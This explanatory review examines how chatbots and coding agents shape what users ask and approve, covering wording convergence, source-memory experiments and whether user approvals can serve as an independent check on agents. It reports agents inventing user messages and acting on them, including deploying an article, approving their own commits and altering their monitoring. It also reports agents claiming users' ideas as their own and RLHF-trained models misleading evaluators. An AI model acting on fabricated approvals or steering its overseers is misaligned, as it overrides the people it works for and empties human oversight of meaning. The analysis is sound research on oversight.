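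This matters because agreement is hard to notice. Participants noticed when a chatbot disagreed with them, but they did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Similarly, few people noticed the slant in the completions that Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied.

The chatbot's offers of more information, rather than its slant, may explain some of the effect on users' questions. Sharma and colleagues quote one query that begins "Yeah, give me that information please" and goes on to request the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. It reads like a response to an offer. If the agreeing chatbot often ended its replies by offering more arguments for the user's side, people who accepted would have scored as seeking confirmation. An experiment that varied the slant and the offers separately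 could show how much each contributes.

Questions are one of the main ways users check a model's work, so a change in what they ask can weaken the check. Suppose a programmer suspects that nothing uses an old session table in a database, and the model's replies support this. The programmer might ask which other tables to remove, when the useful question is whether any code still reads this one. If some code does, the model could answer every question truthfully and the programmer would still not find out. However, findings about political questions may not apply to databases, partly because a programmer who fears losing data has a stronger reason to look for contrary evidence than someone paid to write a 100-word essay.

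### Borrowing wording

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, mostly without realising it. Linguists call this convergence. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examines whether it also happens with chatbots, using up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

Blevins's measure asks whether a prompt is more likely than usual to contain a feature, such as the word "not", when the reply before it contained that feature:

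convergence = P(prompt has the feature, given that the preceding reply has it) − P(prompt has the feature)

If 30% of all prompts contain "not", but 38% of prompts that follow a reply containing "not" do, the score is 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. A score of zero means a word's appearance in the reply makes no difference to how likely it is to appear in the next prompt, and a negative score means people avoid words they have just read. Swapping the roles of prompt and reply measures how much the model adapts to the user.

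Blevins applied the measure to function words, such as articles, pronouns and negations, and to 100 common nouns. For comparison, Blevins also scored two collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogue and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. The average scores in English were as follows:

| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
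| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogue | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, technical support | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another, except in negation, where users scored 0.081 and neither collection of human conversations showed a significant effect. ChatGPT adapted to its users about twice as much as they adapted to it on function words, and about three times as much on nouns. It scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) had already found strong convergence when language models filled in turns of existing conversations, where the other speaker's words were fixed.

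The scores depend partly on how long the messages are. Each score equals the share of replies that lack the feature multiplied by the difference a reply with the feature makes. Suppose 38% of prompts contain "not" after a reply that has it and 22% after a reply that lacks it, a difference of 16 points. If half of all replies contain "not", the score is 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.08, as in the example above. If 95% of replies contain it, the score drops to 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.008, although users respond to the model just as strongly.

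Long messages contain nearly every common function word, and chatbot replies are usually much longer than prompts. The measure therefore tends to understate how much users adapt to the model, and some of the imbalance between users and the model may be due to length. The same problem affects the comparison with human conversations, since the English WildChat sample contains about ten times as much text as the Ubuntu one for the same number of conversations and turns. People might adapt to chatbots more than to one another without this measure showing it. Length probably matters less for nouns, because even a long reply lacks most of the 100 nouns on the list.

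The noun scores also do not record who used a word first. Suppose a programmer mentions a server, ChatGPT repeats the word in its reply, and the programmer uses it again. That raises the programmer's score for adapting to ChatGPT, even though the programmer said the word first. Since ChatGPT repeats its users' nouns so readily, this probably happens often. Two people discussing servers will also both say "server" without either copying the other.

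Blevins found no consistent increase or decrease in convergence as conversations went on. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) did find a gradual change in 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. They measured how often each message used ten kinds of function word, then compared every prompt with the reply before it and with a random reply from another conversation.

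Users' prompts showed extra similarity to the replies they had just read, and this similarity grew slightly over the first ten turns. The model's extra similarity to its user was 1.8 times as large, but it was highest in the model's first reply and then stayed level. The users' gradual change came only from "I", "you" and their variants. The effects were small, and similarity increased in only 50.2% of conversations.

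Users may have said "I" less over time for reasons other than convergence with the model. Chen, Guan and Jeong found that people also said "I" less and less in recorded telephone calls between strangers, which suggests that speakers refer to themselves less as any conversation develops. Because GPT-4o seldom uses the word, a user who followed this pattern would appear to be growing more like the model even without adapting to it. In conversations about coding, users showed no gradual convergence.

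The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they tested different things. Blevins tested whether users respond more strongly to each successive reply, while Chen, Guan and Jeong tested whether users' language ends up closer to the model's. Blevins points out that even if the response to each reply doesn't grow stronger, it could make the users' and the model's language more alike over time.

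We can learn little about ideas from any of this. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases and language diverged in about 57%. The prompt to delete the old session table follows the same pattern.

The evidence that users borrow wording from today's chatbots is correlational, but experiments have shown that replies affect which questions people ask and that hints and clickable suggestions affect how many they send. The high acceptance of offers in ordinary ChatGPT use is also only a correlation. Borrowing is still plausible, because Blevins cites a 1996 finding by the psychologist Susan Brennan that people adopted a computer's terms for things. Researchers could easily test this with a modern model by having a coding agent write "stale sessions" in its replies to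 half of its users and "expired logins" in its replies to the rest, then counting how many people in each group typed the term they had seen.

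## Users and models losing track of who said what

Suppose a colleague asks, a week after the coding session, whose idea it was to clear the stale sessions. The programmer would have to rely on source memory (memory of where an idea came from), which is poor for work done with a chatbot. The coding agent could reread the conversation, but agents have sometimes attributed messages to users who never sent them.

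### How people infer where an idea came from

According to the source monitoring framework, the leading psychological account of source memory, people infer where a memory came from by examining what it is like (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Memory Gap*). A memory of thinking something up may include the effort it took, while a memory of reading it may include how the words looked or where the reader was sitting. When these details are missing, people go by how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind, and an idea that comes easily can feel like their own.

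Chat provides few details that help people remember who said what. The user's prompts and the model's replies appear in the same window, seconds apart and on the same subject, and the model's text is easy to read.

People usually remember things they produced better than things they read. But when their own contributions resemble someone else's, producing some of the material can make it harder to remember who produced what. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material the experimenter gave them, and later misattributed much of it.

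### Ideas and sentences a week later

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory after chatbot use with 184 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and wrote each idea as one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they had to paste in text from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and could edit it only by deleting. For the rest, the software locked the chatbot and disabled pasting.

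About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, did the same for the wording, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Only 18 participants had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about idea's source | Confidence about idea's source | Right about sentence's source |
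|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw data, people answered correctly 65.8% of the time for ideas and 72.8% for sentences, and the sentence figure is lower than all four estimates in the last column. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the four combinations than for judging how often people are right.

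In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, people correctly named an idea's source 92.4% of the time when they had both come up with the idea and written the sentence, but only 37.7% of the time when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. The study reports this as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and they fell from about 12.2 to about 0.6. When the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower than when the person had done both, but people were still right more often than not.

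People were wrong about where these ideas came from 62% of the time, and most of the time they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because people who were only guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

This is probably because the test showed people their sentences but not their original keywords. Someone who assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea would be right only when both came from the same source. Accuracy followed that pattern, though less sharply. Zindulka and colleagues recommend doing a piece of work either entirely alone or entirely with AI, because people's memory was more accurate in those cases. But if people were relying on this assumption, working that way would make the assumption correct without improving their memory.

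A second statistical model, designed to separate memory from guessing, estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they guessed, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit sentences to the AI. This model averages over the four combinations, so it cannot show whether people used the sentence to work out who had the idea.

The prompt "Clear stale sessions too" expresses the model's idea in the programmer's words, the combination that people got wrong most often. If the programmer remembers typing the prompt, that memory will probably make the idea seem like their own too.

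Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had remembered the source correctly. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, accuracy was about 55 percentage points lower than when the participant did both, but average confidence was only about five points lower. Participants were even slightly more confident about the source of these ideas when they were wrong. Their final estimates of how many answers they had got right were on average 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences.

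Some correct answers about ideas may have been marked as errors. The researchers counted an idea as the chatbot's if the person had the chatbot available at the time. Someone who had already thought of a tax on plastic bags could ask the chatbot about it, paste in the chatbot's wording and later correctly remember the idea as their own. Such cases would lower the score for AI-assisted ideas, though probably not enough to explain all the errors.

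Unlike these participants, a programmer can scroll up, and usually approves an action seconds after reading about it rather than a week later. Source memory matters more for later questions, such as why a table is missing or which changes the programmer asked for. The researchers did not test coding.

### Knowing the source and not crediting it

People may also know that an AI wrote something and still put only their own name on it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to publish four postcards from New York on a website that looked like a blog. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one from three AI-written options, and were given another AI-written one. After each, they filled in a form with a blank field for the author. They tended not to see themselves as the owners of the AI's text,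 but they often left the AI out of the author field.

People felt more ownership of the text when they had more influence over it. Half of the participants used a version of GPT-3 trained on their own writing, and the other half used an ordinary version that the researchers described as personalised, but which version they used made no difference to the effect.

People make the same omission with human ghostwriters. In a second study, with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues told some participants that a human ghostwriter had written the text. The gap between whom people considered the owner and whom they named as the author was larger for supposedly human ghostwriters than for AI ones, and people gave similar justifications in both cases.

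People who leave the AI out are not necessarily being dishonest. The name on a postcard normally identifies the sender, much as the "user" label identifies the channel a message came through. The experiments also predate publishers' rules on crediting AI, so people today might answer differently. But these participants had seen the AI's text very recently, and a better memory would not have led them to name it. Anyone who relies on users to declare which prompts came from a model therefore has to account both for users who forget the source and for users who leave it out by habit.

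### Instructions that no user sent

In several documented cases, Claude Code mixed up who said what in a conversation. This should be easy for a language model to tell, because it doesn't have to remember the conversation as a person does. The software includes the earlier messages and their role labels in each request.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It found five typos, produced the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session, it asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for cheap flights, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking itself and saying that was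 enough and that Dwyer would check the missing routes by hand.

Dwyer had turned off the permission checks that might have stopped the article from going out. No lasting harm followed, but some of the cases Dwyer collected in April in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) could have been more serious. One user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then said the user had given the instruction. In another case, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval to save the changes.

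The same month, Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, described similar behaviour in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Claude Code was running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it would write a message to itself, label it as coming from a human and act on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it was monitoring, and it followed them. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

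A commenter on Young's report added a case in which Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of standing instructions. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished, followed immediately by a message approving both steps. The user stopped Claude and objected. Claude agreed that the user had not written the message and said it had made no changes.

These cases differ from influence. A programmer who types "Clear stale sessions too" may have gotten the idea from the model, but still chose to write and send the message. No person wrote "Please deploy", so there was no human decision for the model to influence. Claude Code's next-prompt suggestions are more similar, but a user has to accept and send those, and no user did so here.

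Dwyer and the commenter noticed the invented message because it had only just appeared. A user who looks back a week later may be less certain. In the experiment on ideas and sentences, people said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had made those sentences distinctive. Some users might believe a model's confident claim that they approved something.

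Nobody has published a rate for these errors. Dwyer saw a few in one day and then none for months, and suspects that people notice only when the model gives itself permission to do something bad.

### Faulty labels or invented messages

Dwyer initially blamed Claude Code, the software around the model. On this view, Claude wrote the words as part of its internal reasoning and Claude Code mistakenly labelled them as the user's. That would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had sent them.

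Alternatively, the model may have written the user's next message as part of its own reply. Language models learn to continue all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation. In a chat, special markers separate the two sides, and developers train the model to stop when its own turn is over. If it doesn't stop after asking "Shall I commit this progress?", the most likely continuation is an answer. Even if the software correctly labels all of this text as the assistant's, the model could still misread the answer as the user's. Claude's certainty is weak evidence for faulty labels, because a model that misread its own text could be just as certain.

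In both explanations, the model wrote the words, but the explanations differ on which label the words carried when the model acted on them. The raw message log would show that label. A screenshot usually doesn't, because it captures how the application displayed the conversation, not what the model received.

After Dwyer's April article, readers reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, often in very long conversations. This suggests the problem isn't limited to Claude Code. The software and the model can also both be at fault. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it*, a reply confirmed that Cursor sometimes prompted the model to continue a response as if it had been interrupted, when it had already finished. The model was also copying the markers for user messages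 into its output, where they looked like real messages.

Anthropic has fixed at least two related problems. One, corrected in June 2026, made Claude Code treat scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other programs as keyboard input, so they could approve an action that was waiting for the user's permission. Claude Code was mislabelling the source of these messages, but they didn't come from Claude's reasoning.

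In July, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude Code shows the model when a background task finishes. They now state that no human input has occurred, to stop the model from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This change fits the case in which an approval appeared just after such a notice. It also suggests that the model was inventing some approvals itself, because a reminder to the model would do little to stop software from mislabeling messages.

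Neither entry in the release notes explains Dwyer's cases. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, does not explain them either. It traces a decline in quality to three other changes, including a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic introduced that bug in late March, two months after Dwyer's first report, and it did not affect Opus 4.7, with which Young also saw invented messages.

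A commenter on Young's report worried that invented approvals could become useful to a model. A model inclined to skip a difficult test could generate a user message allowing it, and skipping the test would then no longer conflict with the user's apparent instructions. Dwyer's flight search fits this worry, since the invented message excused Claude from unfinished work. But users often say "That's enough, thanks", so a model merely predicting the next message might write the same thing. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could check whether invented messages excuse the model from work more often than real users do.

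### Agents that present the user's idea as their own

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *XYEval*, a test of how agents respond to bad advice. They added a plausible but wrong suggestion, worded as the user's opinion, to tasks from existing benchmarks. Scores fell for all five models, by as much as 46.7% on one benchmark.

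Wu and colleagues noticed that some agents described the user's misleading suggestion as their own idea. In one task, the user blamed an error in the web framework Django on how its login forms cleaned up usernames. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". The researchers used another language model to find such statements in attempts to fix real software bugs. Agents presented the misleading idea in the first person more than twice as often when the user had suggested it as they did on the same tasks without the suggestion.

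Some increase is expected, because an agent will discuss an idea more often if someone has raised it. "I think" can also express agreement, and people adopt each other's suggestions this way without forgetting who made them. The finding is about how agents describe ideas. A direct test of whether they remember the source would ask them afterwards who proposed each idea.

The wording can still mislead a user. If a programmer guesses that the login forms are at fault and the agent repeats that guess as its own "initial thought", the programmer may believe that they each reached the same conclusion independently.

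### When one model writes to another

Models often receive messages that no person wrote, even when everything is working as intended. One XYEval benchmark tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer, so a model writes every "user" message.

Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* describes how one Claude Code session can message another, for instance to warn it about a change that affects its work. Claude can do this without being asked. If the receiving session is idle, the message starts a new turn, as a prompt from the user would.

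When one Claude Code session sends a message to another, Claude Code tells the receiving model that the message came from another session and not from the user. The message never counts as the user's consent and cannot answer a request for permission. If acting on it requires a permission that the receiving session lacks, the user sees the usual request. The message can still change what the receiving model does within the permissions it already has.

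Anthropic also limits how long some of these exchanges can continue without a person. A session in the Claude desktop app's Code tab can send only a set number of messages to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20, according to its November release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

The boundary is less clear for add-ons called mods, which can attach text when a user submits a prompt. Since November 4, that text has stayed in the user's turn instead of going to the model as a system message. Claude can write mods, and in some modes they turn on without the user's approval. A single user turn can therefore contain both a prompt the person typed and text from a mod the model wrote.

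## Whether user intent can be an independent check on a model

Accurate labels of who wrote each piece of text could stop a model from mistaking its own text for a user's approval, but they would not help when the user approved for reasons the model supplied. Developers rely on users' intentions to constrain models, so it matters how much a model can shape an intention before that intention is no longer much of a check.

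### How developers rely on intent

In the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America. This is more a goal than a description of its models, which OpenAI admits do not yet fully follow the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covers what a model should do when it is unsure what someone wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If a request is unclear or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically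 but asks the user first if the bank details have changed.

OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think longer, and to raise such points when appropriate. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The standard is therefore close to what the user would want on reflection, but the model supplies some of the information that the user reflects on.

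Agents also ask for approval while they work, either for single steps or for a whole plan. Some products add an automated review that compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, so a prompt can serve as a check long after the user has stopped watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to pursue a goal with the agent's help while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

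A judgment of a model's conduct is an independent check if the model did not help produce that judgment. Few user approvals fully meet this definition, because people usually learn about an agent's action from the agent's own description. The definition alone doesn't show how much harm this dependence does.

### The argument and a worked example

The argument that a model's influence weakens approvals has four premises:

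1. An approval is evidence that an action is acceptable only so far as users are likelier to approve acceptable actions than unacceptable ones.
2. Models affect what users ask for and approve.
3. If that influence raises approval of unacceptable actions by a larger factor than approval of acceptable ones, an approval tells an overseer less.
4. A log that records only role labels does not show whether this has happened.

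An overseer here is anyone who relies on the approval, such as the user's employer, the model's developer, or the user looking back at a session. If the premises are true, an overseer with only such a log does not know how much an approval is worth, but the argument does not show that approvals are worthless.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad. Unaided users, who decide without any influence from the model, approve 90% of the good actions and 10% of the bad ones. Influenced users approve 97% and 60%. The figures are hypothetical, but they show how the argument works:

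| | Unaided users | Influenced users |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions approved, out of 950 | 855 | About 922 |
| Bad actions approved, out of 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | About 1.6 |
| Share of approved actions that are bad | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Share of refused actions that are bad | 32% | 41% |

The likelihood ratio is the approval rate for good actions divided by the approval rate for bad ones. It measures how much an approval should change an overseer's opinion:

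odds that an approved action is good = odds before approval × likelihood ratio

Before a user approves an action, the odds that it is good are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. An unaided user's approval raises the odds to 171 to 1, but an influenced user's approval raises them to only about 31 to 1. If users approved good and bad actions equally often, the odds would stay at 19 to 1 and an overseer would learn nothing from their approval.

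The third premise refers to factors because percentage points can mislead. If influence raised approval of good actions from 90% to 97% and of bad actions from 10% to 15%, approval of good actions would rise by more percentage points, but the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 6.5.

### How well people tell good actions from bad

Real users seem to be much worse at this than the unaided users in the example. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny twelve actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke a rule the agent's user had set. In the paper's main example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so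 the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what's in the file.

With a conventional approval prompt, volunteers approved 91.7% of the acceptable requests and 55.0% of the unacceptable ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, close to the ratio for the influenced users in the example, even though the experiment did not vary how the agent argued for its actions. Far fewer than half of real requests are bad, and people who expect few bad requests may look less carefully.

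*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar ratio among people who did not work in software. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of the 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed over a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them. People allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, a ratio of about 2.3.

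Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. This suggests an objection to treating approvals as evidence at all, because an approval gives permission, and permission can make an action acceptable. If someone agrees to buy a $25 lounge pass with their own money, an overseer has little reason to ask whether the purchase was acceptable.

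The objection is right about purchases like this one, provided the person knows what they are agreeing to. It does not apply to facts that consent cannot change. A programmer's approval can only be evidence that an old session table is unused, or that an action won't harm other people whose data is in the table.

### Inattention

The largest published figures on approvals come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

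Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. The rate alone does not show this, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

A test with a planted command is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

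If testers approved ordinary requests as often as Claude Code's users do, the likelihood ratio of their approvals would be 97% divided by 86.4%, or about 1.1, so an approval would carry almost no information. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to justify showing users fewer permission prompts, so it had an interest in finding that people review them badly.

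These figures show inattention, which is a different weakness from steering (a model's influence on what a user wants or believes). Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that the model argued for the planted command or made it sound routine. The testers who let it through probably had no view about it, whereas a steered user may have thought hard about their view but based it on what the model said.

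Approval prompts cause some of the inattention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes most approval prompts in current products as a raw command on a single line, and says that a prompt with no context leaves the user "essentially guessing".

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for running a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, where the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

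Plans are different, since people clearly do judge many of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes having users approve a plan instead of each step, which interrupts them less often. But users may reject a plan simply to ask for changes, so a rejection does not necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. A plan also gives the model more room to steer users than a one-line command does, because it is the model's own account of what should happen and why. Experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Showing users fewer approval prompts and more plans could therefore reduce inattention without reducing steering, and could even increase steering.

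### Every intention has outside influences

The experiments on essays and chat support the second premise, that models affect what people write, believe and ask. However, none measured approvals of an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

One reply is that every intention has some outside influence. Programmers get ideas from colleagues, manuals and old forum posts, and people don't usually dismiss their decisions as worthless for that reason. If a check had to be free of all influence, no human judgment would qualify.

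But a check only has to be independent of the thing it is checking. An auditor can learn accounting from anyone, but should not rely on the company to say how much money it has in the bank. If a colleague wrongly tells the programmer that the session table is unused, that mistake is independent of the model's, so the model might still find code that reads the table and point out the error.

If the programmer's belief about the table came from the model and the model is wrong, the person who is supposed to catch the error is wrong for the same reason. In the worked example, unaided users let through only 5 of the 50 bad actions because they usually noticed what the model had missed. If users got all their beliefs about those actions from the model, they might approve all 50.

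Independence is therefore a matter of degree and can vary within one session. The programmer who typed "The login page is slow" had watched the page load, so that complaint is good evidence of a problem regardless of the model's later output. The same person's opinion about the session table may do little more than repeat the model's output. A colleague's opinion wouldn't add much either if the colleague had asked the same model.

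### When influence makes approvals better

Good suggestions can help users say what they want. If a programmer asks an agent to clear old sessions, a suggestion that adds "but only the expired ones" may express the programmer's intention better than the original request. A model can also warn a user that an action is risky. Such influence makes approvals more informative. This is consistent with the third premise, which applies only if influence favours unacceptable actions.

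Hossain and colleagues provide an example of helpful influence. They randomly varied neither the agent nor its actions but compared four ways of presenting a request, with 20 volunteers using each:

| What the volunteer saw | Acceptable requests approved | Unacceptable requests approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.67 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.08 |
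| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.69 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.55 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of reorganising it is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Better decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds in the last row compared with 16 in the first.

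The last version improved people's decisions even though it showed them a lot of machine-written text. The text came from a separate program, which recorded what the agent had actually done, quoted the user's rule word for word, and stated the combined effect without calling it a violation. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop", which these volunteers could do, at least in part.

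An agent's own explanation is less likely to help in this way when the agent is wrong. If it proposes a bad action because of a mistaken belief, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake. Sincere explanations would then make both good and bad actions look good.

Influence is also likely to make approvals weaker evidence, for an arithmetical reason. Unaided users in the worked example already approve 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, so influence can multiply the first rate by at most 1.1 and the second by as much as ten. Influence that makes people more agreeable in general will therefore lower the likelihood ratio.

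The ratio of users' approval rate for good actions to their approval rate for bad ones can fall even if the model's influence mostly favours good actions. In the example, the influence reverses 70% of users' mistaken refusals but only 56% of their correct ones. Approval of good actions rises from 90% to 97%, while approval of bad actions rises from 10% to 60%, so the ratio falls from 9 to about 1.6.

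Influence gets about 67 more good actions approved and 25 more bad ones. That trade is worthwhile if a bad action does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. This may be true of code formatting, where a bad change takes a minute to undo, but it is plainly false of deleting live data.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students up to ten minutes each to judge programs from a small model, before and after it was trained on a stand-in for human approval. The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4, while the programs barely improved, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. The students were judging finished code, not an agent's proposed actions, and today's models are far stronger. But the result shows that the condition in the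 third premise can hold without anyone intending it.

### Endorsing an idea that came from a model

Another objection is that when someone thinks over a suggestion and agrees to it, the decision is theirs, whoever had the idea. In the coding session, the model offered to add a cache and the programmer replied, "Yes, add the cache." If the programmer understood the offer and thought it over, it would be strange to say the decision was the model's.

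Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades. Harry Frankfurt held in the 1970s that people act of their own free will when they act on desires they want to have, however they came to have them. On this view, "Yes, add the cache" and "Delete the old session table" are both entirely the programmer's decisions, even though the programmer wrongly believed that the table was unused.

Other philosophers think the history of a decision matters. Gerald Dworkin argued that people are autonomous only if their endorsement has "procedural independence". He distinguished influences that subvert people's capacity for critical reflection from those that improve it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process that gave them a desire if they had attended to that process.

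Christman's test gives different results for the two prompts. The programmer who approved the cache saw the model propose it and did not mind, so learning where the idea came from would change nothing. The programmer who asked to delete the table would probably withdraw the instruction, or at least check the code first, on learning that the only reason to think the table was unused was a few loosely worded sentences in the model's replies.

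By this test, the prompt whose idea came from the model is more autonomous than the one the programmer thought of and typed unaided, whose autonomy is doubtful. A search for model-originated ideas would suggest the reverse, but whether users know enough to judge an action matters more than who proposed it.

It is less clear whether the model manipulated anyone. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, describes manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. The model offered the cache openly, but the assumption that the cache handles every login is easier to miss. Even so, the model may not have meant to mislead the programmer, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires that intent.

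Overseers do not have to settle this, because an approval can be autonomous without being good evidence. Suppose the model had misdiagnosed the slow login page, and the programmer had carefully considered its explanation and agreed to the cache. The approval would be the programmer's own on any of these accounts, but it would not have caught the error, because the programmer was reasoning from the model's diagnosis.

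The objection also covers only approvals that people have considered. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the repetition may reflect fatigue, and that they distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A programmer who has approved a command twenty times may never have decided that it was a good idea.

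### What an overseer can learn from the log

The fourth premise is the easiest to defend if the log contains only labels and decisions. In the worked example, influence raises the overall approval rate from 86% to about 95%. The rate would also reach about 95% if developers instead improved the model so that only 20 of its 1,000 actions were bad, and users approved 97% of the good actions but still only 10% of the bad ones. Two bad actions would then get through, compared with 30 in the influenced case. An overseer who sees the approval rate rise cannot tell which of these has happened.

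Most logs include the model's replies, so a reader can see when a user approved something the model had offered. But the reader cannot tell from the logs what the user would have decided without the offer.

An overseer could also wait to see how approved actions turn out. If they keep breaking things, the approvals are evidently unreliable. This works well for frequent, reversible mistakes but poorly for rare, permanent ones, which are the main reason for asking a person to approve actions in advance.

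### The power to refuse

The most practical objection to the argument is that users can still refuse what a model suggests, and the worked example partly supports it. Influenced users still stop 20 of the 50 bad actions. Their refusals are also better evidence that an action is bad, since 41% of the actions they refuse are bad, compared with 32% for unaided users. Someone who refuses despite the model's encouragement is more likely to have a good reason. An overseer with limited time might benefit from checking refusals first.

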